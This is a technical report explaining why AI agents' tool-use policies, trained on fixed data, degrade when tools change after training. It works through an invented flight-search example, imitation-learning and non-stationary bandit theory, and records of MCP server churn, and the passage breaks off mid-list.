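# Why tool-use policies trained on fixed data fail when the tools change

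## Tool-use policies and the ways tools change

A language model by itself produces only text. An AI agent combines a model with software that turns some of that text into actions, many of which are calls to tools such as search engines, databases, code libraries and web services. A tool-use policy is the rule that determines the model's next step, either another tool call or an answer, from everything the model has seen so far in the task. This rule is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers train it on data from one period, but the tools keep changing after the model's release. Operators rename, break, repair and shut down their tools, and competitors release better ones.

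Early research examined whether a model could pick a suitable tool and write one valid call. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift since then towards long chains of calls, in which an agent also has to recover from failures. In a chain, a changed tool can cause an error several steps before anything looks wrong.

The following sections use an invented example. A software travel agent has two flight-search tools, Alder and Birch. When its developers collected the training data, Alder covered more airlines and rarely failed, so most of the recorded calls are to Alder, with Birch as the fallback.

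### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight from Leeds to Lisbon on 14 March. The harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools, puts the request into the model's context (the text the model can read at that moment) along with a description of each tool. A description usually has a name, a sentence or two on the tool's purpose, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. The model picks a flight-search tool called Alder and fills in the origin, destination and date. The harness sends this structured request to Alder's server and adds the reply to the context. The model then uses the longer context to choose its next step. It may try Birch, another flight-search tool, for a lower fare, look for flights on the next day, or answer. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a call.

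Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, explains that the model never runs the tool or sees its code. It receives the schema and the results. Alder's operator can therefore rewrite the whole service, and the change can reach the model only through the schema or the results.

Researchers write the policy as π(a | h), the probability that the model takes action a after history h. In this report, h is everything in the context, including tool descriptions and any memory the harness has retrieved. Xu and colleagues instead start the history with the user's request, add an action, the tool's reply and a new observation at each step, and treat stored memory as a separate input. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, including its calls, replies and messages.

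Two training methods shape π. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights to make each action in a set of recorded trajectories more probable given the history before it. If 95 of 100 recordings open with a call to Alder, the model will tend to open with Alder too, even if the recordings don't contain the reason for that choice. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model choose its own actions and rewards good results. Xu and colleagues state the general aim as the expected task reward minus λ times the cost of the trajectory, where cost can include the number of calls, delay, fees or risk, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. A model trained this way may learn when a second search on Birch is worth the wait, but it learns this from how Alder and Birch behaved in the training environment. A policy trained on a fixed dataset is static if nobody updates its weights afterwards.

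Harnesses vary a good deal. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires four elements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; a tool interface; management of what enters and leaves the context; and controls, such as limits and checks, that work whether or not the model follows instructions. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight components and collect evidence that it affects what a fixed model achieves. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The sixfold ratio is unreliable because the benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the scores represent one success and six, and because, as Gertler and colleagues note, the comparison did not equalise computing effort. Scores also differed in their CORE-Bench example, where GPT-4o solved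 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness built for that benchmark and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. A test of changing tools has to rule out effects of the harness, since one that drops error messages or shows an old tool list could make a sound policy look poor.

Many harnesses get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that servers use to offer tools to AI agents. The harness, or a client program inside it, sends a `tools/list` request to get the tool definitions and a `tools/call` request to run a tool. When the project released its current version in July 2026, its main developer kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads do not measure the number of users, but the figure suggests that many agents may now depend on tools that someone else maintains.

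### Where an agent's knowledge of a tool sits

The travel agent can hold records of Alder in three places: its weights, the description in its prompt and its stored memory. Each record can go out of date while the other two remain correct.

Training can store knowledge of a tool's exact signature in a model's weights. Anthropic publishes schemas for a few common operations, such as editing files or running shell commands, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use those exact signatures. The company reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, and recovers from errors better. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it comes without figures. If the claim holds, changing a signature could remove some of that advantage. Some tool versions are also tied to particular models. According to AWS's *Anthropic Claude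 tool use*, each dated version of the computer-control tool works only with certain models, and the server rejects a request that pairs Claude Opus 4.7 with the October 2024 version.

The description in the prompt is easier to replace, but someone has to do it. *I-PTC* (2026), a paper on agents that call tools through code, reports that developers typically write each description by hand once and then treat it as ground truth, even when its gaps cause the same mistakes repeatedly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can add further delay because a client may keep a copy of the tool list. Under MCP's *Caching* rules, the server attaches a lifetime to the list, but only as a hint. Suppose Alder's server sets the lifetime to five minutes and changes an argument after one. A client can keep showing the old description for four more minutes without breaking any rule. A notice from the server invalidates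 the copy immediately, and an unexpected error gives the client a reason to fetch the list again before the lifetime expires.

Stored memory consists of notes that the agent carries from one task to the next, for instance that a certain call to Alder worked last week. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term schema drift for when a service updates its interface and makes such notes invalid. The survey describes version tracking and validation of these notes as essential but rare, and warns that without them the share of invalid notes will keep growing. In *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*, Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026) imagine one interface update that reaches two users. The light user's agent fails once and recovers. The heavy user's agent has old notes and learned procedures built on the former interface, and the failure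 spreads into unrelated work. The position paper uses this case to argue for a new kind of benchmark and does not test it experimentally.

The records can also conflict. Suppose Alder renames its argument `date` to `departure_date` and updates its description. The context now contains both the correct schema and a note from last week saying to use `date`, and the weights also make the model more likely to use `date`. The system's design doesn't determine which record the model will follow.

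### Fixed weights without fixed behaviour

A static policy can still act differently from one call to the next, because its input h grows with every reply even though the function π stays the same. If the first call to Alder returns an error that names `departure_date`, the next call can use the right argument with no change to any weight. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes this as normal behaviour for Claude, which retries an invalid request two or three times with corrections before it apologises to the user.

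The information in a model's context measurably affects how well it copes with changed tools. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, without retraining it. The tests altered tool descriptions, argument names and the list of candidate tools but kept each tool's function the same. On 300 dialogues from a benchmark called DICE-BENCH, the model made the correct call in 71.3% of cases after these changes. A second attempt with the identical prompt raised accuracy to 72.7%, and a second prompt that stated the call was invalid and listed the available tools raised it to 75.3%. Accuracy reached 81.3% when the harness checked each call and, for invalid ones, gave the model the failed call, the specific errors and a clean summary of the tool. On 200 tasks from a second benchmark, the same four figures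 were 59.0%, 61.0%, 62.5% and 79.5%. Detailed information about the fault therefore helped much more than a second attempt alone. However, in the last condition the harness also restricted the model to the tool it had chosen, where the provider allowed that, and left more room for the output, so the error messages can't account for all of the improvement.

This kind of adaptation has two limits. First, it lasts only as long as the history does. In a new conversation, the travel agent starts without the error message and may repeat the failed call with `date`. A harness can save what was learned. In *I-PTC*, a second agent reads the errors from each batch of tasks and adds a sentence or two to the description of every tool method involved. Agents in later sessions then see these additions. Second, how the model reacts is itself part of π, so training has already set how likely it is to retry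 Alder, switch to Birch or give up after a timeout.

### Four kinds of change

A tool's usefulness is how much calling it improves the expected result of a task compared with the best alternative, after accounting for the resources the call uses. Tools change in four ways that can alter their usefulness or what the agent must do to benefit from them.

A tool's availability changes when the tool disappears or comes back. For example, Alder might close for a night or permanently. A good policy can switch to Birch if Birch still works. But if both are down, no policy can find a fare, and success falls because the task is harder, not because of a fault in what the model learned.

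An interface change alters a tool's name, its arguments or the format of its output. For example, `date` may become `departure_date`, or a price field that held a number may now hold text with a currency sign. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their artificial changes with 11 entries in the official change records of Notion and Stripe, two companies whose services other software calls. Six entries matched the artificial changes to documentation and arguments, three resembled additions to or mergers in the list of neighbouring tools, and two were larger restructurings. The entries show that such changes occur, but 11 is far too few to estimate how often.

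A tool's reliability changes when it accepts the same calls and returns the same format but works better or worse. For example, Alder begins to time out on one search in five, or returns yesterday's fares.

Relevance differs from the other kinds of change because it can shift even when Alder itself stays the same. Suppose Alder finds the lowest fare in 90% of searches and Birch in 80%, at equal cost. Alder's usefulness relative to Birch is plus 10 points. If Birch then adds the budget airlines and rises to 95%, Alder's usefulness falls to minus 5 points, though every call to it works exactly as before. Relevance also shifts when the tasks change, as when customers start to ask for trains, and when the range of questions the model can answer from training alone changes. Anthropic advises against using a tool for such questions, and a newer model may be able to name the airport that serves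 a small town without the lookup its predecessor needed.

### What the agent can learn of a change

How hard a change is to handle depends heavily on what information about it reaches the context. In the easiest case, the tool's description is current. In the next, the description is stale, but an error message shows what has changed. In the third, the change is silent, meaning that neither the description nor any notice reveals it and only the tool's results can show it. The table applies these three levels to the flight example.

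| Kind of change | Current description | Stale description, explanatory error | Silent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | The harness removes Alder from the list | A call to Alder returns a notice that the service has closed | Alder returns an empty list, as if no flights existed |
| Interface | The schema shows `departure_date` | The schema shows `date`; the error names `departure_date` | Alder starts to read 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March |
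| Reliability | The description warns that fares may be a day old | An error states that the fare index is incomplete until evening | Alder returns yesterday's fares without a warning |
| Relevance | Birch's description lists the budget airlines | Alder rejects a request for trains as outside its coverage | Birch adds the budget airlines and its description stays the same |

A client may not have a current description of a server's tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification allows the set of tools on a server to change over time. A server that has declared support for change notices "should" send one to subscribed clients, but in such documents "should" is a weaker requirement than "must", and clients that never subscribed are not entitled to a notice.

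The middle column depends on how informative the error is. The same specification distinguishes execution errors from protocol errors. Execution errors come from the tool itself, and clients should pass them to the model. One example in the specification is "Invalid departure date: must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025." That message explains what was wrong with the call and supplies the current date, which no training data could have contained. Protocol errors cover malformed requests and unknown tools. Clients may pass these on or leave them out, and models are less likely to recover from them, according to the specification. A renamed tool can therefore leave the model worse off than a renamed argument, because an error that only reports an unknown tool doesn't include the new name.

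Silent changes are the hardest to notice. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites work in which Kraishan injected several types of fault into tools and found that agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that, among the calls that the model got right before their alterations and wrong afterwards, an automatic check could detect 20 of 22 on one benchmark and all 45 on the other. However, they chose alterations that leave the tool's function intact, so their test doesn't cover silent changes such as stale fares or swapped dates. A new description gives the model a new history to read, which is covariate shift if the right action for each history stays the same, whereas a silent change can make a different action right for a history that looks the same, which is concept shift.

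The change in the bottom right cell of the table, where Birch silently improves, is harder to detect. If Alder returns yesterday's fares, a booking at the quoted price will fail, which gives the agent a sign that something is wrong. But Birch's improvement doesn't affect Alder's replies, so an agent that calls only Alder can collect thousands of them without any sign that it should switch. It has to call Birch to discover the improvement.

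## What theory predicts when tools change after training

Anyone who builds a training set for tool use decides which calls were worth making. The model learns those decisions and keeps them after the tools change. Results from imitation learning and the mathematics of repeated choice show how much this can hurt performance and what an agent needs to recover.

### How a dataset fixes a judgement of usefulness

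Toolformer, an early tool-using model from Meta, is a convenient case because its makers wrote the decision down as a formula. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, started with GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it five tools, which could do arithmetic, tell the date, translate into English, search Wikipedia or answer factual questions. The model proposed calls at various points in ordinary text, and the researchers ran them. They kept a call only if

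L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ_f

Here L⁺ is the model's loss (its prediction error) on the text after the call when it has both the call and the tool's result. L⁻ is the smaller of its losses with no call and with the call but no result. The threshold τ_f is the minimum amount by which L⁺ must be below L⁻. Each loss is a weighted sum of −log p over the tokens (short pieces of text) that follow, where p is the probability the model gave each one. The weights fall to zero after five tokens, so a result counts only if it helps the model predict those five.

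Suppose a sentence gives an airline's baggage fee as 35 euros and, for simplicity, only the token "35" counts. Without a tool call, the model gives "35" a probability of 0.05, which is a loss of 3.0. When a lookup tool returns the fee, the probability rises to 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.5. The call reduces the loss by about 2.5, which is above a threshold of 1. If the tool later returns last year's fee and the probability drops to 0.04, the same call slightly increases the loss and would not meet the threshold. The call would also fall short if a newer model already gave "35" a probability of 0.40 without help, because it would then reduce the loss by only 0.4.

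The filter's outcome depends on the tool's reply, what the model can predict unaided, and the text, all of which can change after the researchers have run the filter. The threshold, τ_f, can also become outdated. If calls become slower or more expensive, a call should have to improve the model's predictions by more to be worth making. Schick and colleagues set the threshold separately for each tool to keep enough examples. Raising it from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the examples with Wikipedia searches from 207,241 to 13,944, and those with calculator calls from 3,680 to 138.

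The formula also doesn't compare one tool with another. L⁻ describes only the model without a result, so a call to Alder could pass the filter even if Birch would have helped more. Rerunning the filter on Alder alone would not reveal that Birch had improved.

Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the surviving calls. Each example contained the call and its result but not the margin by which the call had passed the filter, so the model had no direct record of which calls were barely worthwhile. On a test of factual completions, the trained model called the question-answering tool in 98.1% of cases. The researchers had encouraged calls by letting the model start one whenever the marker for a call was among its ten most likely next tokens. They also allowed only one call per input, to prevent endless loops, so the model could not try a second tool if the first failed.

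### Covariate shift and concept shift

Two quantities are enough to distinguish the ways such a judgement can fail. Let P(h) be how often the agent encounters history h, and let Q(h, a) be the expected result of taking action a after h and acting as well as possible from then on. The right action, a*(h), is the one with the highest Q(h, a).

Under covariate shift, the distribution of histories P(h) differs between training and use, but the best action a*(h) is the same for every history. The agent meets unfamiliar situations, but the actions its data shows to be best are still correct. Under concept shift, a*(h) differs for some histories that the agent meets, so the action that was best in training is now wrong even though the situation looks familiar.

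Whether a changed tool causes one or the other depends on what the agent can see. Write z for the actual condition of the tools, for instance whether Alder's fares are fresh or stale. The agent can't observe z directly, so the value of an action is an average over the possible conditions:

Q(h, a) = Σ_z P(z | h) · Q(h, a, z)

A silent change leaves the context h the same but alters P(z | h), the probability that Alder is in condition z given that context. This can change which action is best for the same h, which is concept shift. If Alder's operator instead announces the stale fares in the tool's description, h changes to include that information about z, and the best action for the old h stays the same.

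One breakdown can cause both concept shift and covariate shift. When Alder fails silently, the agent's first call is a case of concept shift, since the request and the tool list look the same as they did in training. If Alder then returns several empty lists in a row, covariate shift follows, because Alder rarely failed in the recordings and the model has seen few such histories. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts without any new interaction during training. It distinguishes data that covers too little of an unchanged environment from an environment that changes after the data is collected, so that formerly optimal actions stop being optimal.

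### What imitation theory covers

The classical theory of learning from demonstrations deals with covariate shift. It compares a learned policy π with the expert π* who produced the recordings. Each attempt has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Suppose the learned policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, measured on the histories that the expert encounters. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can then compound, so that the extra cost grows with the square of T:

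J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The square arises because one wrong action can lead to histories the expert never produced. The data has no examples of these, so in the worst case every remaining step also goes wrong. A slip at the first step can spoil T steps, a slip at the second T − 1, and so on, for a total of about half of T². With ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 4, whereas 20 unconnected predictions with the same error rate would produce only 0.2 errors on average. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems show this quadratic growth, so no better general guarantee is possible for plain imitation.

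Their remedy, called DAgger (for dataset aggregation), collects demonstrations for the histories that the learner itself causes. The first round trains a policy on the expert's own attempts. In each later round, that policy acts, the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there, and the researchers add these labels to the dataset and train again on everything. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

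J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

where ε_N is the error of the best available policy on the situations collected over N rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the travel agent sends a badly formatted date, an expert can fix it on the next call, so u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. When the agent buys the wrong non-refundable ticket, even an expert may be unable to repair the damage. In the worst case u grows with T, and the improvement over plain imitation disappears.

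Both bounds limit the learner's cost only relative to the expert's, so neither protects against a changed tool. Suppose the expert always tried Alder first and the model copies this perfectly, so ε is zero. If Alder's success rate then falls from 90% to 30%, the model still matches the old expert and the inequality still holds, but the expert's cost, J(π*), has risen sharply. More recordings from before the change can reduce ε but not J(π*), because they show the expert making the same choice, which is now wrong. They may still help indirectly if some of them show the expert switching to Birch after a failure.

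DAgger can correct the advice if the expert knows of the change and labels new situations after it, but the old labels remain in the pooled dataset. If 900 old examples open with Alder and 100 new ones open with Birch after histories that look the same, a model that reproduces the frequencies in its data will still choose Alder nine times in ten. To prevent this, the developers would have to discard the old examples, give them less weight or add something to the context that distinguishes the two periods.

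### The cost of a broken tool, in numbers

Suppose each search either finds the right fare or fails. Alder succeeds with probability 0.9 and Birch with probability 0.6, but then Alder's rate falls to 0.3. An agent that calls only Alder now succeeds 30% of the time. An agent that tries Birch whenever Alder visibly fails succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If a task has five such steps and all must succeed, the first agent completes it with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002 and the second with probability 0.72⁵ ≈ 0.19.

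| Strategy | One step, before | One step, after | Five steps, before | Five steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder only | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Birch only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Alder, then Birch after a visible failure | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Birch, then Alder after a visible failure | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.19 |

The five-step gap between 0.002 and 0.19 is a factor of about 80, and it comes entirely from what the agent does after a failure. In the last two rows, the order of the tools doesn't affect success, but it does affect the number of calls. After the change, starting with Alder takes an average of 1.7 calls per step, and starting with Birch takes 1.4. So an agent can keep its outdated preference for Alder and lose only time, provided that it notices failures and acts on them.

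The table also shows how much of the drop comes from a harder task and how much from a poor policy. After the change, no agent with one try at each tool can do better than 0.72 per step, so the changed tools account for the drop from 0.96 to 0.72. The further drop to 0.30 happens because the agent fails to use Birch.

If the agent can't detect Alder's failures, for example because Alder returns plausible but wrong fares, it never falls back to Birch, and the third strategy performs the same as the first. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.30 per step, with no sign that anything is wrong. Even if it were told about the change, it could reach only 0.60, by calling Birch from the start, because it couldn't tell which of Birch's answers needed checking. An agent that detects half of Alder's failures would succeed with probability 0.51 per step and about 0.03 over five steps.

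These figures assume that the agent never mistakes a success for a failure, that a failed call does no lasting harm, that a second call has no drawback except the time it takes, and that Birch's chance of success is the same whether or not Alder has just failed. In practice, both tools may fail on an obscure route. If Alder now succeeded only on searches where Birch would also succeed, falling back on Birch would succeed with probability 0.60 instead of 0.72. The figures also assume that the five steps are independent. If one cause, such as an outage lasting all afternoon, decided the outcome of all five, an agent that called only Alder would finish the whole task 30% of the time instead of 0.2%.

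### No policy can react before it sees a result

When a tool changes silently, an agent can avoid the first bad call only by luck. The tool Alder might still work, or it might have broken overnight without notice. The agent's context is the same in both cases until the first affected result arrives. Because a policy chooses based on that context, it calls Alder with the same probability in either case. A policy that calls Birch first would do better if Alder had broken but worse if Alder still worked.

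Which tool the agent should call first depends on q, the probability that Alder has broken. Suppose the agent may use only one tool per search and learns afterwards whether the search succeeded. Alder then succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − q) + 0.3q, which is above Birch's 0.6 as long as q is below one half. Calling Alder first is therefore the right choice for almost any realistic q, even though it sometimes turns out badly.

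Each search result gives the agent evidence about whether Alder has broken. A failure is seven times as likely if Alder has broken (0.7) as if it hasn't (0.1). Starting from q = 0.05, one failure raises the probability of a break to 27%, and a second in a row raises it to 72%. An ideal agent would therefore try Alder twice and start the third search with Birch. A fair test should measure whether an agent changes its behavior and how many results, of what quality, it needs first, without counting the first failure against it.

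### Why a changing tool needs repeated sampling

Mathematicians study this kind of choice as the multi-armed bandit problem. In each of T rounds, a player picks one of K arms and sees only that arm's reward. Here the arms are tools and the rounds are searches. Regret is the total reward lost compared with a player who always picked the best arm at the time. In the non-stationary version, an arm's average reward can change at any time, even while the player is not using it.

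A common strategy, the upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and plays the arm with the highest score. The bonus is large for arms with few plays. This works well when the rewards have fixed averages, but years of good results can hide a recent decline. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed two versions that forget. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past result by a factor γ, slightly below 1, in each round. With γ = 0.99, a result from 100 rounds ago counts for 37% of a new one. Sliding-window UCB ignores everything except the last τ rounds and gives arm i the score

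average reward in the window + B√(ξ · log(min(t, τ)) / N)

where t is the current round, B is the largest possible reward, ξ is a constant and, as *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) defines it, N is the number of times the player chose arm i within the window.

Suppose the window is 200 searches, rewards are 0 or 1, and ξ = 0.5. Alder has averaged 0.9 over 190 recent calls and Birch 0.6 over 10. Alder scores 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 and Birch scores 0.6 + 0.51 = 1.11, so the next search goes to Birch. The scores balance when Birch has about 15 of the last 200 calls. Calling Birch that often means four or five fewer successes in every 200 searches as long as nothing changes. But it gives the agent recent evidence about Birch if Birch improves, and the agent's old successes with Alder drop out of the average if Alder breaks.

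A simulation by Garivier and Moulines shows what happens without forgetting. It had 10,000 rounds and three arms, with success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The third arm rose to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at round 5,000. Ordinary UCB found the improvement quickly because it had played the third arm so rarely that the arm's bonus was still large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first arm. Both versions that forget old results wasted far less time, but the researchers had tuned those versions to the length of the simulation and the number of changes, which a real agent wouldn't know in advance.

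They also proved that a player can't avoid the regret that comes from sampling. For any strategy, there is a pattern of changes under which its regret is at least a constant times T divided by its regret when nothing changes. Ordinary UCB's regret grows only with log T in a stable world, so in some changing world its regret must be at least on the order of T / log T, which grows almost as fast as T. No strategy can keep its regret below the order of √T both when nothing changes and under every pattern of changes.

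The number of abrupt changes is only one way to describe how unstable the tools are. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, used a variation budget V, which limits the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any arm's average reward. Alder's fall from 0.9 to 0.3 uses up 0.6 of it, whether it happens overnight or over a month. They showed that the lowest worst-case regret that any strategy can guarantee is of the order

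(K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

apart from a factor that is logarithmic in the number of arms. Leaving out constants, two tools and one such fall in 1,000 searches give a regret of about 106, or 0.11 per search. If the same fall is the only one in 8,000 searches, the figure is 0.05 per search, because the agent has longer to benefit from what it has learned. But if tools keep changing at the rate of 0.6 per 1,000 searches, V grows along with T and the regret stays at 0.11 per search forever. Besbes and colleagues explain the result by a conflict between remembering and forgetting: old results make an estimate less noisy but also more likely to be out of date.

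Wei and Srivastava (2021) proved in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that versions of UCB can reach this rate by forgetting, whether they restart periodically, use a sliding window or discount old results. But *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) reports that no window length gives sliding-window UCB the best possible growth of regret with T when there is at most one change. This doesn't contradict Garivier and Moulines, because their guarantee includes a constant that grows as the arms get closer together, while the later result takes the worst case over all such problems.

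One might hope that perfectly reliable results would remove the need to sample. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that they don't. Without any noise, one call to a tool reveals exactly how good it is at that moment, but an inferior tool can still become the best without affecting the results of the one in use. This is the case of Birch silently adding the budget airlines. Zhang calculated how the loss after one hidden improvement depends on r, the regret that the player accepts when nothing changes. For two tools and a known gap g between them, the best achievable worst-case loss is, up to constant factors, the smaller of gT and

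g√T + g²T / (r + g)

With a gap of 0.3 and 10,000 searches, an agent that gives up nothing to monitoring can lose about 3,000. Giving up 3 reduces the possible loss to about 300, and giving up 30 reduces it to about 60. A little sampling therefore protects the agent from most of the loss, but an agent that drops a tool after one bad day and never calls it again has no such protection.

The lower bounds in this work apply to any strategy that uses only past results, so a language model with no other information can't beat them. A real agent may have more information than the player in a bandit problem, because a current tool description or an explanatory error can reveal a change without any sampling. It may also have less, because the player always sees its reward and remembers every round. An AI travel agent may never learn whether the fare it quoted was the cheapest, and if its harness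 keeps no memory between conversations, it starts each one with no past results.

### Fixed weights can still carry an adaptive strategy

Sliding-window UCB is a fixed rule, but it adapts when an arm changes because its input includes recent results and its designers made it respond to them. A neural network with fixed weights can do the same if training has produced a suitable function from histories to actions. This is a good objection, and the main one, to the idea that static policies must fail when tools change.

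In meta-reinforcement learning, the developer tries to produce such functions by training one policy across many environments without revealing which one it is in. To score well, the policy has to work that out from its results and adjust. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the policy adapts through its memory of the current attempts. The travel agent, for example, could train on thousands of tasks in which Alder sometimes works, sometimes fails and sometimes recovers, and the best tool differs from one task to the next.

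Policies trained only on recorded data also have a reason to adapt, even if the world never changes. In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) note that a limited dataset D is compatible with many possible environments M. Bayes' rule gives each a probability, P(M | D), and the best policy maximises the expected result over all of them. Each new observation makes some of these environments less likely, so the best action depends on the whole history of the attempt. They prove that a policy that looks only at the current state can do far worse.

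The paper's simplest example is a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked, and an image that shows which one. A policy that misreads the image walks to a locked door. If its choice depends only on the image and its position, neither of which has changed, it tries the same door until the attempt ends. An adaptive policy rules out that door and tries another. The travel agent's repeated calls to Alder after a failure are similar, except that a language model has the failure in its context. It gets stuck only if training gave it a strong tendency to repeat the call anyway.

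Ghosh and colleagues then built a learner that keeps several competing estimates of how good each action is. During an attempt, it gives more weight to the estimates that best match what has happened so far. In the room with four doors, it often succeeded even when only one of its estimates was correct. After training on recordings from 1,000 mazes, it solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for a cautious policy that didn't adapt. With 200 training mazes, the figures were 31% and 23%. The result with 200 mazes is more persuasive, because the difference with 1,000 is no larger than the reported margin of 4 points on each figure. On a standard set of simulated robot tasks, the gains were small, which the researchers attribute to data that rarely left more than one plausible strategy. The experiments show that a policy can resolve uncertainty left by its data, but every environment stayed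 the same throughout an attempt, so they don't test a tool that breaks after the data was collected.

### What adaptation requires of the data

The earlier calculation with Alder shows why the training data has to include failures. An agent that gave a 5% chance to Alder having broken needed two failures to change its mind. Had it started at exactly zero, Bayes' rule would have kept the probability at zero after any number of failures. Training data in which Alder always works pushes a policy towards that zero. Neural networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and a language model is trained on plenty of text about failing websites before it is given any tools, so the probability it assigns to failure is unlikely to be zero. How far that general knowledge carries over to its choice of tools has to be tested by experiment.

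Besides varied tools, the recordings or practice tasks must include the evidence that distinguishes a working tool from a broken one, and the policy must be able to see the same evidence in use. If the harness had removed error messages from the training histories, the policy could not have learned to connect those errors with the switch to Birch. The right action must also vary with the evidence. A thousand recordings of Alder failing, each followed by another call to Alder, would train the policy to keep calling Alder. To learn to return to a tool, the policy needs examples in which an abandoned tool works again, and the data can include such examples only if something retries the tool.

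Ni and colleagues describe the needed abilities as memory, exploration and self-correction, and argue that common training methods can weaken exploration. Conservative methods for learning from recordings avoid actions that are rare in the data, because the learner has no reliable estimate of their value. Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model's behaviour, and later reinforcement learning may not widen it again. Some studies that Ni and colleagues cite suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses behaviours it already has. If the model almost never calls Birch, practice gives it few chances to learn that Birch is good. Ni and colleagues argue for this sequence of events in a position paper, without new experiments.

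When an unfamiliar tool may charge a card or delete a file, a policy that stays close to its training data is safer. Ni and colleagues therefore accept some conservatism, as long as the policy can still revise its choices when results contradict them. They also list open theoretical questions, including which datasets favour adaptive policies over static ones and when learning in context is enough without changing the weights.

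## Records of real tool changes and benchmarks built from them

How much a static policy loses depends on how often its tools change and in what way. The theory takes both as given, so estimates have to come from records of real tools. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected such records for MCP servers in *MCPEvol-Bench* and used them to design a benchmark in which agents repeat the same tasks with altered tools. The records show that the tools change rapidly. Benchmark scores fall as the tools change, but an outdated policy is only one of several explanations.

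### How quickly tools change

Liu and colleagues found 1,869 MCP servers on Smithery, a site that hosts them, that clients could reach over the internet. They tested each one weekly for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% (about 1,360 servers) in the first week to 52.0% (about 970) in the twelfth, a net loss of roughly 3% of the working servers per week. At that rate, the number of working servers would halve in 23 weeks.

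According to the paper's detailed results, 48% of the servers were not working by the end. The 20.7% that its introduction gives as the share of unavailable servers is the difference between the first and last weeks. Both are net figures, so they don't show failures in one week that were offset by recoveries in another. They also count every server equally, whether it has thousands of users or none.

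Two errors, "Bad Request" and "Internal Server Error", account for most of the decline. Liu and colleagues attribute both to updates that left parts of the software incompatible. That is plausible, but the cause can't be determined from either error alone. A server may also return "Bad Request" because the client's request is out of date.

A server can keep working while the tools it offers change. To measure this, Liu and colleagues downloaded published versions of MCP servers from NPM, a public store of JavaScript packages. They found 1,461 packages and could run 515, which had 9,273 versions and 6,436 distinct tools in total. Between a server's first version and its latest, developers modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated 22.1%. The paper's introduction describes the combined 54.6% as "deleted or replaced", which overstates the loss because developers kept most of these tools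 in modified form. The figures also cover each server's whole history, however long, so they don't give a yearly rate.

The more tools a task needs, the more likely it is that at least one has been removed or changed. If a task uses four of the original tools and each one changes independently, the chance that all four still exist in the latest version is 0.779⁴, or 37%, and the chance that all four are unchanged is 0.454⁴, or 4%. Tools on the same server tend to change together, so the true figures are probably higher, but still much lower than for a single tool.

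Early tool-use benchmarks such as ToolBench sent agents to live web services. Liu and colleagues cite StableToolBench (2024), by Guo, Cheng and colleagues, on how changed addresses and discontinued services made the scores unstable. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a more recent benchmark of command-line tasks, which found faults in 28 tasks, about a third of the total. The second most common fault, in 43% of the faulty tasks, was drift, in which something the task depends on had changed. The maintainers removed such dependencies where they could and kept the rest at fixed versions. This makes scores comparable over time, but it also removes the changes that an agent would meet in real use.

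### Which changes are common, and which the records miss

Liu and colleagues sorted the changes they found into 18 patterns. The same six were most common in the NPM packages and on Smithery:

- a new description of a tool
- an added tool
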